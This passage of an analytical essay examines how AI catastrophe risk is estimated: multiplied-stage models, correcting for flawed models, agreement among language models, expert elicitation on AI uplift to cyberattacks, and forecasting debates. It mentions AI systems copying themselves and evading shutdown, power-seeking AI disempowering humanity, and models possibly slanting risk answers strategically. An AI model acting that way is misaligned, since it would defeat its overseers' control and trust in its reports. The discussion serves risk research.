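Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, replied that the blogger's numbers aren't conditional just because he says they are. If ordinary training has failed, alignment has turned out to be harder than the blogger expected, so better methods are more likely to fail as well. Suppose the chance that those methods fail rises to 60%, and so does the chance that nobody shuts the systems down. The total then triples to 7.8%. Harms also points to routes outside the five steps, including deliberate misuse of AI. The blogger gives misuse an 8% chance, three times his figure for misalignment.

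The blogger had anticipated the charge and answered that people also make the opposite mistake of accepting a detailed story without noticing how many things must be true for it to happen. Splitting a scenario into steps raises the estimated risk, rather than lowering it, when the steps are conditions for survival. In Harms's example, a 99% chance of surviving superintelligence each year implies a 63% chance of extinction over a century.

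In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), Jeff Kaufman defends estimating an outcome by multiplying the probabilities of its stages. Yudkowsky had called Kaufman's estimate of the chance of reviving cryonically frozen people an "egregious example" of the fallacy. Kaufman notes that businesses routinely use this method to predict how many potential customers will buy something. He says it works much better than guessing the final figure, although he gives no data. He also admits that his first version had so many entries for "other" problems that they implied a 75% chance of failure. A reader pointed this out and he corrected it, but the same excess pessimism in a holistic estimate could be impossible to find.

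Carlsmith makes the related point that a bias in one method doesn't show that another is better, and that someone who forecasts a conclusion directly may overlook how much has to happen first. As a check, he recast his argument with three premises instead of six and again got about 5%. This is weak reassurance, because he had deliberately kept his numbers consistent. He also reports that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he was thinking about.

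Holistic estimates are at least as exposed to such influences. A change of wording moved the AI Impacts respondents' forecasts of full automation by 56 years. In MacGregor and Armstrong's experiment, people who estimated totals directly expected 39% of their answers to be within 10% of the truth, but only 11% were. Those who built their estimates from parts were slightly less overconfident, expecting 33% and achieving 9%. An analyst's confidence in her own overall judgement is therefore weak evidence that it is right.

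### Allowing for a flawed model

Even if every parameter is correct, a model with the wrong structure can give the wrong answer. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to allow for this. Let X be the catastrophe, and let A mean that the argument behind the estimate is sound. The model supplies only P(X|A), the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is sound. The full probability is:

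P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

Suppose a model puts the risk at one in a million, there is a 1% chance that the model is flawed, and the risk is 1% if it is. Then:

P(X) = 0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0001

The risk is about one in 10,000, a hundred times the model's figure. Almost all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw, so refining the model's parameters would hardly change the total.

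A 1% chance of a serious flaw isn't especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and even then some flawed papers would go unretracted. Yet experts sometimes quote probabilities that leave no room for error. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that CERN's Large Hadron Collider would cause a black-hole disaster. The chance of a mistake in the physics must be far greater.

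Ord and colleagues describe a flaw in the safety case for an earlier collider, at Brookhaven National Laboratory. A key analysis put the chance of creating a kind of matter that would consume the Earth at less than two in a billion per year. The analysis had around 30 steps, so even a one in 10,000 chance of error at each would give about a 0.3% chance of at least one mistake. The collider had run for five years before Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that the Earth's survival was weaker evidence of safety than the analysis had assumed, because nobody would have been around to observe its destruction. The flaw turned out to be harmless, since their corrected limit on the risk was even lower, at less than one in a trillion per year, but the experts who relied on the report hadn't known that.

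One objection is that a flaw could just as easily mean the true risk is lower. Ord and colleagues answer that when an estimate is already tiny, almost any other value is higher. This doesn't apply to the larger figures common in the AI debate. If there is a 20% chance that the bowtie model is flawed, its 12.8% estimate becomes about 11% if the risk given a flaw is 5%, and about 20% if it is 50%. A flaw may also leave the estimate unchanged. *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* gives the example of a lottery that may be fixed. A fix would invalidate the usual calculation of the odds, but it gives no reason to expect that Bob in particular will win.

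The formula needs an estimate of how likely the catastrophe is if the model is wrong, and that estimate has to come from judgement outside the model. A modeller could build a second model of the possible errors, but that could be wrong too. Ord and colleagues accept that nobody has much idea what value to use for the colliders. But a modeller who reports only the model's output in effect sets the second half of the formula to zero, which is also a judgement and usually a worse one.

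### Agreement among 241 language models

The language models in Kauk's November 2026 study are a good test of whether agreement among many judges helps when no single judgement is reliable, because their estimates were so close. The models came from 33 developers, and their average estimate of the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment was 10.2%. Newer models' estimates were closer together, but not higher on average. The standard deviation was 5.5 percentage points for models released before 5 March 2026 and 3.4 for later ones.

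Kauk gave the models four labels for the cause but no threat model. At the default settings, 88% of answers were "rogue AI". But the prompt's description of that label included AI systems that optimise flawed objectives, drift from their goals, seek power or deceive people, so two answers of "rogue AI" could refer to quite different events.

Shared training data is a further reason to discount the agreement. If the errors of any two judges have a correlation of r, averaging n judges is only as informative as averaging this many independent ones:

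n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

If the correlation between 241 judges were 0.5, a figure chosen only for illustration, together they would provide about as much information as two independent judges. If all the models learned from the same published polls, asking another hundred of them would add almost no information.

Copying may not be the whole explanation. More expensive models, which are usually more capable, gave higher estimates: 13.2% for a typical model at the expensive end, compared with 7.0% at the cheap end. Kauk suggests that newer models may agree because they are beginning to understand their own abilities, but notes that more shared training data would produce the same pattern. A better test would be to train models without any published estimates of the risk. If they still gave about 10%, copying would be a less likely explanation for their agreement.

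Jackson and colleagues see a further problem with using language models as experts on AI risk, because the models are judging systems of their own kind. More capable models might even slant their answers strategically.

Human analysts are less alike than language models, but they also share sources. Carlsmith says that the people he talks to most about AI risk are "*heavily* selected for being concerned" about it. Ten such people could all put the risk at 10% because each had found a separate reason or because they had all heard the same argument. Readers could tell which only if the analysts wrote their reasons down.

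### Whether such numbers can guide policy

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, object to both written models and holistic estimates. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that governments have to prioritise among risks, and that they give little attention to some, such as alien invasion. A probability therefore needs some grounding before it can justify a policy. Astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path from the laws of motion, and insurers have records of past fires. An AI catastrophe would be a unique event that depended on human choices as well as technology, so neither method would apply. Narayanan and Kapoor describe probability estimates for it as speculation laundered through "pseudo-quantification".

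A written threat model doesn't by itself make a risk estimate well supported, because multiplying six unsupported numbers gives an unsupported result. It does, however, separate out the steps that researchers can test.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that rough probabilities are unavoidable when someone has to make a decision. The engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* had no large statistical trials to rely on, but NASA still had to decide whether to launch. Doing nothing about AI is also a choice. The comparison makes AI forecasts look a little better grounded than they are, though, because the engineers could learn from earlier shuttle flights.

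*A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (Hickman, 2024) also defends using probabilities for rare and unique events. Hickman, a product manager at the forecasting platform Metaculus, argues that numerical forecasts let us track who predicts AI progress well. This is an advantage over vague warnings, but a good record of forecasting next year's AI systems is only indirect evidence of skill at predicting extinction.

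In a comment under the essay, Aryeh Englander points out that uncertainty "cuts both ways". Narayanan and Kapoor say that certain restrictive policies are likely to increase existential risk. If nobody can estimate that risk reliably, it is hard to see how they can be confident that these policies would increase it. Englander prefers policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates, including very low ones.

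How much this helps depends on the policy's cost. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion and a safeguard would halve its probability. If the safeguard costs $1 billion, it is worth buying whenever the risk is above 0.02%, so an analyst who says 0.1% and one who says 10% should both support it. If it costs $200 billion, it is worth buying only when the risk is above 4%. The two analysts should then disagree about buying it, and Narayanan and Kapoor are right to ask what either estimate is based on.

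### Several models instead of one

At the 2026 workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe, participants moved towards a compromise of building several written models and comparing them, partly because different decisions need different models. A regulator checking whether an AI system has crossed a risk threshold needs a model that is clear about what happens near that threshold, while one choosing between countermeasures needs a model of how each would work.

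Using several models also reduces the danger of a shared blind spot. If a second, independent model gives the same one-in-a-million risk as the first, and also has a 1% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in 10,000. If one sound model is enough to establish the figure, and the risk is still 1% when both are flawed, the overall risk falls from about one in 10,000 to about one in 500,000.

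The models have to be independent for this to work. If half of each model's chance of being flawed comes from an assumption they share, the overall risk falls only to about one in 20,000. Two teams that rely on the same benchmark or consult the same experts could easily share such an assumption.

Physicists used a similar strategy in a later safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider, which Ord and colleagues praise for combining several arguments. The physicists argued that any tiny black holes would quickly evaporate. In case that was wrong, they argued that the black holes would be unable to shed their electric charge, and so would be as harmless as natural ones. In case that was wrong too, they showed that black holes able to consume the Earth quickly would have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

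Weather forecasters go further and average their models, giving more weight to those with better records. Nobody can do that for AI catastrophes, so modellers would have to weight the models equally or by judgement. Jackson and colleagues expect disagreements between models to be useful in themselves, because comparing the models can show which assumptions lead to the different results. The main drawback is that each extra model needs more expert time, and workshop participants already feared that risk modellers had too few resources to keep up with new dangers.

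Analysts' holistic estimates can be part of the comparison if the analysts record them before seeing the models' results. If an analyst estimates 10% and the models give 0.1%, it would be more useful to ask her which routes to catastrophe she has in mind, and check whether any model includes them, than to choose a figure in between. Choosing a figure in between is tempting, though. MacGregor and Armstrong mention an earlier experiment in which people with two estimates of the same quantity, made by different methods, generally did this.

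## Whether experts given the same model reach the same numbers

If a written model makes expert judgement reproducible, people who fill in the same model should reach similar numbers. Researchers have begun to check this for AI risk, though only with small groups and a few models.

### Carlsmith's six premises

A dozen invited reviewers and 21 superforecasters have assessed Joseph Carlsmith's argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*. The argument has six premises about what will happen by 2070, and Carlsmith gave each a probability assuming the earlier ones are true.

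| Premise | Carlsmith's probability |
|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand what power would do for them | 65% |
| 2. People have strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| 3. Systems that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| 4. Some systems in use do seek power in unintended ways, and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
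| 5. This grows until AI systems have permanently disempowered almost all of humanity | 40% |
| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Carlsmith's probabilities for the premises multiply to 5.1%. In May 2022, about a year after publishing the report, he raised his total to more than 10%. He gave no new figures for the premises, so readers can't tell which ones he had changed his mind about. Small increases would have been enough, since raising the first five probabilities to 75%, 92%, 46%, 75% and 46% gives 10.4%.

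His revision is the closest thing to a test of same-panel reproducibility, but a poor one, because he may have had good reasons to revise. In a proper test, researchers would ask the same people again after they had forgotten their answers but before much new evidence arrived. SaferAI asked each expert twice in its studies, but with a discussion in between that was meant to change their answers. Same-panel reproducibility is therefore untested for human experts on AI risk.

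In 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment asked 21 superforecasters to estimate Carlsmith's premises. Their median total was 1%. On the last three premises, their medians were 25% against his 65%, 5% against his 40%, and 40% against his 95%. Those three differences alone would make the total about 49 times lower. The premise about permanent disempowerment contributes a factor of eight, more than the other two combined. Carlsmith gave a 40% chance that failures causing $1 trillion of damage would lead to humanity permanently losing power, though he noted that this is only about six times the damage from Hurricane Katrina and far short of permanent disempowerment.

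The superforecasters' published figures don't multiply to their total. Their last three medians multiply to 0.5% even if the first three premises are certain, and to 0.1% with Carlsmith's figures for those premises. This may just be because the product of the medians needn't equal the median of the overall estimates. But someone who rebuilt the total from the medians could easily get a tenth of the group's own figure.

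The superforecasters' answers to separate questions produced a higher figure again. They gave a 40% chance of artificial general intelligence by 2070 and, if it does arrive by then, a 6% chance that out-of-control AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2200. Multiplying the two gives 2.4%. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the 1%, because the later deadline allows 130 more years for the catastrophe.

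Nate Soares, one of the invited reviewers, rejected most of the structure. He gave the first premise 85%, then substituted two claims of his own, roughly that aligning such systems would be very hard and that using misaligned ones would end in catastrophe. He gave each of these 95%, and his total was above 77%. Soares and the superforecasters read the same report, yet their estimates differed by a factor of at least 77, although they weren't really filling in the same model.

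Carlsmith warned that each extra premise tends to lower the overall probability, as in the multiple-stage fallacy. Everyone who uses his six premises is exposed to the same bias, so it wouldn't show up as disagreement between them.

Carlsmith also accepted that people who disagree about a premise may interpret it differently. He thought the overall outcome, permanent disempowerment by 2070, was less ambiguous than the steps leading to it, which is a difficulty for advocates who expect narrow questions to be clearer. He encouraged others to word the premises more precisely, but cautioned that very precise versions could leave out some of the scenarios he was worried about.

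### Two panels and one step of a cyberattack

A better test is to give two groups the same narrow question. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a SaferAI pilot that did this, though the organisers had split the experts up only to keep the discussions manageable.

The question was about a criminal gang that uses targeted phishing to get into a large American company and then has to create and install malware there. The organisers told the experts that the gang would succeed at this step 25% of the time without AI. The organisers then showed the experts five hacking puzzles from the Cybench benchmark, from the easiest to the hardest. For each puzzle, they estimated the gang's chance of success if it had an AI model that could solve that puzzle but nothing harder.

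The organisers invited twenty experts, and nine came to the two-hour online workshop. The organisers excluded two who had misinterpreted the question, and two others left after an hour. Panel A had four members for the first two puzzles and three for the rest, while Panel B had three and then two. The panels had no obvious difference in make-up, because the organisers had separated people from the same organisation and included both public and private sector members in each panel.

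The table gives the final estimates. The times are how long the fastest human team took to solve each puzzle.

| Hardest puzzle the AI model can solve | Panel A, average and range | Panel B, average and range | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28% (28–29%) | 27% (25.5–30%) | 1 |
| 42 minutes | 42% (35–45%) | 28% (27–28%) | 14 |
| 123 minutes | 39% (32–45%) | 30% (both 30%) | 9 |
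| 244 minutes | 58% (55–60%) | 33% (both 33%) | 25 |
| 330 minutes | 72% (70–75%) | 38% (both 38%) | 34 |

Lorenz and Fritz report an average gap of 16.6 percentage points between the two panels' estimates. The panels gave similar estimates for a weak AI model, which they expected to leave the gang's chance of success close to the 25% baseline that everyone had been given. For a strong model, Panel A expected an uplift of 47 points and Panel B only 13.

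Panel A reasoned that many gangs have limited technical skills, so an AI model that could solve hard puzzles would help them a great deal. Panel B reasoned that the puzzles were too tidy to provide much evidence about real malware, which involves many interconnected problems, and that few criminals would know how to get the best out of an AI model.

For each puzzle, the experts had seven and a half minutes to read the material and answer, five minutes to discuss it within their panel, and two and a half to revise their answers. The discussions brought answers within each panel closer together, but they did not bring the panels closer to each other on the hard puzzles. For the 244-minute puzzle, Panel A's answers began 20 points apart and finished 5 points apart, while the gap between the panels' averages grew from 18 points to 25. One member of Panel B wrote that the discussion had persuaded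 them to think less about how hard a puzzle was and more about whether it resembled a real network.

The discussions had some value. Another member of Panel B first answered 75% for the easiest puzzle, which looks like a misunderstanding, and changed this to 30% after talking to the others.

Chance could account for much of the gap between the panels, because only five experts completed all the puzzles. If their opinions had been fixed beforehand, a random split into panels of three and two would have put the two most sceptical experts together in the smaller panel one time in ten. But panel members probably influenced each other as well, because by the later puzzles they had heard their own panel's arguments several times and never the other panel's.

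If SaferAI had run only one panel, it would have found experts in close agreement, on either 72% or 38%. If the gang's attacks would cost $100 million a year without AI and nothing else in the model changes, AI adds $187 million a year under Panel A's figure and $52 million under Panel B's.

Combining the panels doesn't solve the problem. Murray and colleagues report that an AI model able to solve everything in Cybench would raise the gang's chance of success to between 40% and 65%. None of the five experts gave a final answer in that range for the hardest puzzle.

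The question also left out details that participants wanted to know, including how good the company's defences were, how long the gang had, and whether the AI model could solve the puzzle every time or only once. Murray and colleagues noticed that people had answered with slightly different assumptions. They recommend writing much more detailed scenarios and using tests that more closely resemble real attacks, so that experts have less to infer.

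### Nine experts and fifty estimates each

SaferAI's later study of ransomware gave people more time. Murray and colleagues explain that they had experts work in their own time because a model can have tens of parameters. (Lorenz and Fritz cite the same study as Barrett et al.) They approached 43 cybersecurity experts, of whom nine took part. Each expert estimated ten parameters at five levels of AI capability, which made 50 estimates. Each estimate consisted of a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and the expert's confidence that the truth lay between them, so each expert gave 200 numbers. The experts then repeated all their estimates after a workshop run by superforecasters.

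The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of criminal groups, than about probabilities. Disagreement about quantities also grew as the imagined AI model became more capable, while disagreement about probabilities stayed about the same.

The experts agreed more closely on probabilities partly because a probability can't exceed 100%. If a step already succeeds 60% of the time, AI can raise that rate by a factor of at most 1.67, which limits how far experts can disagree. The number of groups has no comparable limit, so an expert could raise it from 10 to 500. The closer agreement on probabilities therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the experts understood those steps better.

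The modellers supplied a baseline value for every parameter and asked only how AI would change it. All nine experts would therefore have started from the same figure of 10 ransomware groups, even if none of them knew how many there are. The study tests whether experts agree about the uplift, but provides little evidence about whether they would have agreed on the baseline.

The discussion narrowed the differences only moderately. On Lorenz and Fritz's measure of relative spread, the human panel fell by about a quarter, from 0.73 in the first round to 0.55 in the second.

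The experts' written reasons give little indication of why they changed their estimates. They left 13% of the reasons blank and mentioned the panel's average in fewer than 1% of the rest, even though their estimates had moved towards it. Lorenz and Fritz sorted human and simulated experts' reasons into 11 types, such as pointing to a technical limit or questioning a test's relevance. Once the panel and the parameter were known, the types of reason explained only about 2% more of the variation in the estimates.

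Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their answers were further from the group's average. They usually should, if everyone on the nine-person panel is equally informed. The correlation between width and distance, calculated separately for each expert, varied from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38, so some experts were about as confident when they were far from the average as when they were close to it. This doesn't show that they were wrong, since the whole panel could have been far from the truth.

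Two answers were odd. One expert gave a value three times lower than the baseline, although the question was about how much AI would help the attackers. Murray and colleagues think this person may have ignored the baseline. Another gave the same answer for all five levels of AI capability. That could be carelessness, but someone who thinks AI makes no difference to that step should also answer this way.

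Other features of the procedure may also have produced agreement. The experts saw all the puzzles together, in order of difficulty, and Murray and colleagues suspect this encouraged them to raise their estimates steadily. In the earlier pilot, some participants said they had felt drawn to give a higher number each time. A second panel given the same form would feel the same pressure, so a matching upward trend in its estimates would be weak evidence that the trend is real.

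### Simulated experts

No second human panel has filled in the ransomware model, but AI language models have done so several times. SaferAI had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play experts with five professional backgrounds, such as malware analyst, and compared the estimates with the human panel's. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human figures on average and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower.

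Those errors multiply because the expected loss is the product of the number of groups, the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage from each attack. If the simulated experts' figures for groups and attempts are both 70% lower than the human experts', their expected loss is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 of the human figure, or about one-eleventh, before any difference in the damage from each attack. Murray and colleagues found that the human panel's increase in total risk could be more than ten times the simulated one, even though the two sets of probabilities matched closely.

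Lorenz and Fritz reran the pilot as well as the ransomware study. In the pilot, their GPT-5.1 panel was on average 5.0 points from the human Panel A, and their Claude Opus 4.1 panel was 12.8 points from it. Both were closer to Panel A than the human Panel B was, but this is a weak test of agreement with human experts because the two human panels were so far apart.

In the ransomware study, the simulated panels again did well on probabilities. The table gives the median answers on the number of attacks for the most capable AI model the experts were asked to imagine. The last row is the product of the first two, so it is only a rough guide.

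| Quantity | Baseline supplied | Human panel | GPT-5.1 panel | Opus 4.1 panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |
| Attempts per year in total | 2,000 | 12,000 | about 8,400 | about 158,000 |

The Opus panel expected about 13 times as many attacks as the human panel, and 19 times as many as the GPT panel. SaferAI's simulated experts had given lower quantities than humans did, so changing the AI model can change both the size and the direction of the difference from human estimates. SaferAI's eight other cyberattack models all use Sonnet 4.5 for their uplift estimates, and their totals could be very different with another AI model.

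The simulated panels' written reasons don't explain the gap. Both mentioned the same limits on the number of criminals, such as law enforcement and a saturated market. They differed over how far that number could rise before the limits took effect, and neither wrote that down in a way a reader could check.

Discussion barely reduced the difference between simulated experts that used different AI models. In the first round of the ransomware study, simulated experts with different backgrounds but the same underlying AI model were 2.4 points apart, while those with the same background but different AI models were 4.8 points apart. After the discussion, the first figure had fallen to 0.5 points and the second only to 4.4. Within each of the two simulated panels, the experts had moved toward agreement, much as the human panels did in the pilot.

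A panel's narrow spread is thus a poor guide to how certain anyone should be. Suppose five experts answer 20%, 30%, 40%, 50% and 60%, and after a discussion each moves halfway towards the average, to 30%, 35%, 40%, 45% and 50%. The range has halved, but the average is still 40%, so if the true figure is 70%, the average is as wrong as before. The discussion improves the estimate only if people move because of better arguments or evidence. If they move because they don't like being outliers, it hides their disagreement, as happened with the one Opus panelist who had read the ransom question as intended.

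Lorenz and Fritz advise analysts to gauge uncertainty better by looking at the spread of estimates before the discussion and at the differences between underlying AI models. They also tested simulated experts on questions with known answers, such as how often an AI agent succeeds at a set of hacking tasks. The two leading AI models' average errors were only about 4.5 to 6 points, but the ranges that simulated experts called plausible contained the right answer in 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark.

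Adding more simulated experts of the same kind does not help either. Lorenz and Fritz also reran a 2019 study of how much melting ice sheets will raise the sea level. Enlarging the GPT panel from five members to fourteen left its estimates and its range of uncertainty almost unchanged. For a high-warming scenario in 2050, both simulated panels gave a median rise of about 65 millimetres, compared with 120 for the human experts. For 2300, the medians of the two simulated panels differed by a factor of 2.6.

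Excessively narrow ranges can distort a model's total as well as its stated uncertainty. In two of SaferAI's nine models, current AI systems appeared to *reduce* the expected loss from attacks. One explanation the simulated experts gave was that today's AI tools might mislead skilled attackers and slow them down. But Murray and colleagues also blame the ranges. For quantities, SaferAI uses a distribution whose average is:

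Average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6

Suppose the baseline damage from an attack has a lowest value of zero, a most likely value of $1 million and a highest value of $11 million, which gives an average of $2.5 million. A simulated expert then estimates that AI would raise the most likely value to $1.2 million, with a range of only $1 million to $1.5 million. The average falls to about $1.2 million, so AI appears to halve the damage in the model's total, even though the expert meant that it would make attacks more damaging.

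The pilot and the reruns both suggest that a new panel is likely to match the old one when AI changes a supplied baseline only slightly. A new panel may give a very different answer for a far more capable AI system, or for a quantity with no upper limit. These latter estimates matter most for catastrophic risk, since an AI model that raises a gang's chances from 25% to 28% is of little concern.

Language models make this quick and cheap to test. Rerunning the ransomware study with GPT-5.1 took 11 minutes and cost about $11, whereas a human panel can take months. Analysts could run the same simulated panel a hundred times with each of several AI models to measure how stable the simulated answers are, though it would be harder to establish whether those answers are right.

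### Teams that build their own models

Reproducibility is harder to test when each team builds its own model, because the teams have to choose the steps as well as the numbers. Engineers have tried to test it by having several teams assess the same plant.

In the 1980s, the European Commission's research centre at Ispra in Italy ran exercises in which teams from different countries analysed the reliability of the same nuclear plant systems. The teams' answers differed widely. They had used different failure data and made different assumptions about what counted as part of the system, what mistakes operators might make and which components could fail together. When they all worked from the same fault tree, their answers came closer together, which suggests that much of the disagreement had come from how they structured their models.

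The ASSURANCE project later ran a similar exercise for chemical plants, in which several European teams assessed the same ammonia storage facility. Their estimates of how often particular accidents would happen differed widely, but they agreed much more closely on which accidents were the most serious. This supports Jackson and colleagues' suggestion that two models may usefully agree on a ranking even when their totals differ.

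In the International Human Reliability Analysis (HRA) Empirical Study, teams of analysts predicted how control-room crews would cope with simulated emergencies. The organisers could also compare these predictions with what real crews did in a simulator at Halden in Norway. Predictions varied between methods, and sometimes between teams using the same method, because analysts still had to judge what would make a task difficult for the crew.

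These teams had plans of the plant, records of component failures and decades of shared practice. People who model AI catastrophes have much less to go on, so they will probably disagree more when they start from scratch.

No one has run such an exercise for AI, but comparing two existing models shows how hard the results would be to interpret. The bowtie model gave a 12.8% chance of losing control of advanced AI by 2070. Multiplying the probabilities Carlsmith gives his first four premises, up to the point where power-seeking AI systems have done $1 trillion of damage, gives 13.5%. The two estimates nearly agree if "losing control" means reaching that point, but if it means permanent disempowerment, Carlsmith's figure is 5.4%, less than half the bowtie model's. The models also aren't independent, because the bowtie modellers took some of their inputs from published surveys and expert estimates.

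### With and without the model

None of these AI studies compares experts who were given a written model with similar experts who weren't. MacGregor and Armstrong made that kind of comparison, randomly assigning people to estimate either a total or its parts, but they asked about quantities such as the world's wheat harvest.

The ransomware panel's disagreements therefore don't show that the model failed. The same nine people might have disagreed more if SaferAI had simply asked them how much damage AI-assisted ransomware would do. They might also have disagreed less, since they would have estimated one uncertain number instead of ten that multiply together.

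The existing estimates can't show whether sharing a model brings experts' numbers closer together. AI Impacts' respondents had no shared model, and the middle 90% of their answers ran from 0% to 70%. Carlsmith's readers had his model, yet the superforecasters' median was 1% and Soares's total was above 77%. But the two surveys asked different people different questions, and the superforecasters' median doesn't show how low individual answers went. To isolate the model's effect, researchers would have to split one group of experts at random, give the model to only one half, and ask both halves for the probability of the same carefully defined event.

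## Whether experts disagree over concepts or over evidence

Suppose Alice puts the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 1%, and Bob puts it at 40%. Both think extinction is very likely if AI sets off explosive economic growth by 2030, and very unlikely otherwise. Alice gives such growth a 1% chance and Bob gives it 44%. By 2030 they will know whether it happened, and they will then agree almost completely about the risk. A written threat model helps in this kind of dispute because it would show that nearly all their disagreement is about one step, whether AI will set off that growth.

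If Alice and Bob instead differ over what counts as a catastrophe, or over whether long theoretical arguments deserve any trust, no event in 2030 is likely to settle their disagreement. Writing down the steps might help them see the difference, but they still wouldn't know what evidence to wait for.

In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2024) tried to find out whether people who worry about AI and people who mostly don't disagree over concepts or over evidence. Their study followed the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, where the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Four months of discussion did not materially move either side (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*). Some readers suspected that the two sides had not spent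 enough time on each other's arguments.

### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 "sceptics" and 11 "concerned" participants. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two subject experts who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field, many of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study.

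The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants debated on an online forum and held one-to-one video calls every two weeks, in which each person had to summarise the other's views. The organisers defined an existential catastrophe as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with either fewer than a million people alive or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year.

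The sceptics' median estimate for such a catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12% during the project, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The 0.001 and 0.25 that Lohn uses in his triplets are therefore the initial medians, and his 250-fold gap had narrowed to about 167-fold by the end. The ratio between the groups' initial means, 0.54% and 28.4%, was much smaller, at 53-fold. The sceptics also disagreed among themselves, with initial estimates from one in a billion to 3%.

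Even the small changes in estimates had little to do with the debate. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates. Three said this was because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. Another had learned more about how often other species died out after humans appeared. A fifth now thought it more likely that AI would take over without causing a catastrophe as the study defined it, and the sixth gave no reason. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered them, and one corrected a typing error.

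Adversarial collaborations, in which opponents work together to find out what would settle their dispute, seldom end with one side adopting the other's view. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of the scholars surveyed said that someone had changed their beliefs, 24% said nobody had, and about 41% said it was complicated. The participants in the AI collaboration were also unusually unlikely to change their minds. The organisers had chosen them because they disagreed strongly, and the sceptics had already kept their estimates low throughout the earlier tournament. The result is therefore better evidence about committed opponents than about experts in general.

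### Searching for the deciding evidence

The organisers and participants thought of about 250 possible "cruxes", questions whose answers would change people's estimates of the risk. The participants then made forecasts on the most promising ones, nearly all of which would have an answer by 2030. For each, they estimated how likely the event in question was and how high the risk of catastrophe would be if it happened.

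A good crux is a question that could reasonably go either way and whose answer would change someone's estimate of the risk. For example, someone who puts the risk at 20% might think there is a 35% chance that AI systems will copy themselves and avoid shutdown by 2030. If they did, she would raise her estimate to 28%, and if not, she would lower it to 15.7%. Her estimate would move by about 5.6 percentage points on average. By the study's measure, this question would be about as informative as the ones that mattered most to the concerned group.

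Participants forecast whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could work out how to copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown. This question was one of the best cruxes for bringing the two groups together. For the median pair of opponents, learning the answer would reduce the expected gap from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

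The table gives each group's median answers for six of the cruxes. Before considering any crux, the groups put the risk at 25% and 0.1%.

| Event by 2030 | Chance it happens: concerned | Chance it happens: sceptics | Risk if it happens: concerned | Risk if it happens: sceptics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI models can copy themselves, gain resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 1% | 25% | 1% |
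| Experts picked by the concerned group accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 5% | 2% | 0.1% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their own risk estimates | 20% | 3% | 6% | 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30% | 5% | 28% | 1% |
| Two major powers are formally at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 2% | 40% | 0.2% |
| AI systems kill people in two separate events, more of them the second time | 5% | 0.25% | 17% | 1.3% |

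The groups disagree about how likely most of these events are, but they disagree far more about how much the events would change the risk. Both groups give a theoretical solution to alignment a 5% chance, but such a solution would remove most of the risk the concerned group sees and leave the sceptics' estimate unchanged. No answer to any single question in the study would bring the groups' median risk estimates within a factor of ten of each other.

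This doesn't show that the dispute is about concepts, because the facts that would settle it may only emerge after 2030. The sceptics' low estimates also limit how far any question could be expected to move them. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently think there is a 20% chance that she will soon raise it to 1%, because that possibility alone implies an estimate of at least 0.2% today. The organisers also didn't ask what participants would think if several surprising things happened at once, so nobody knows how much of the gap a combination of cruxes would close.

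For each group, the most informative question that would be resolved by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The sceptics would pay attention if superforecasters became worried, and the concerned group would if alignment researchers became less worried. Rosenberg and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that participants expect trusted peers to change their views only in response to important new information. That is a sensible reason to update, but it would be hard to put into a written model, because participants think decisive evidence could exist without being able to say what it would be.

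### Different readings of the same question

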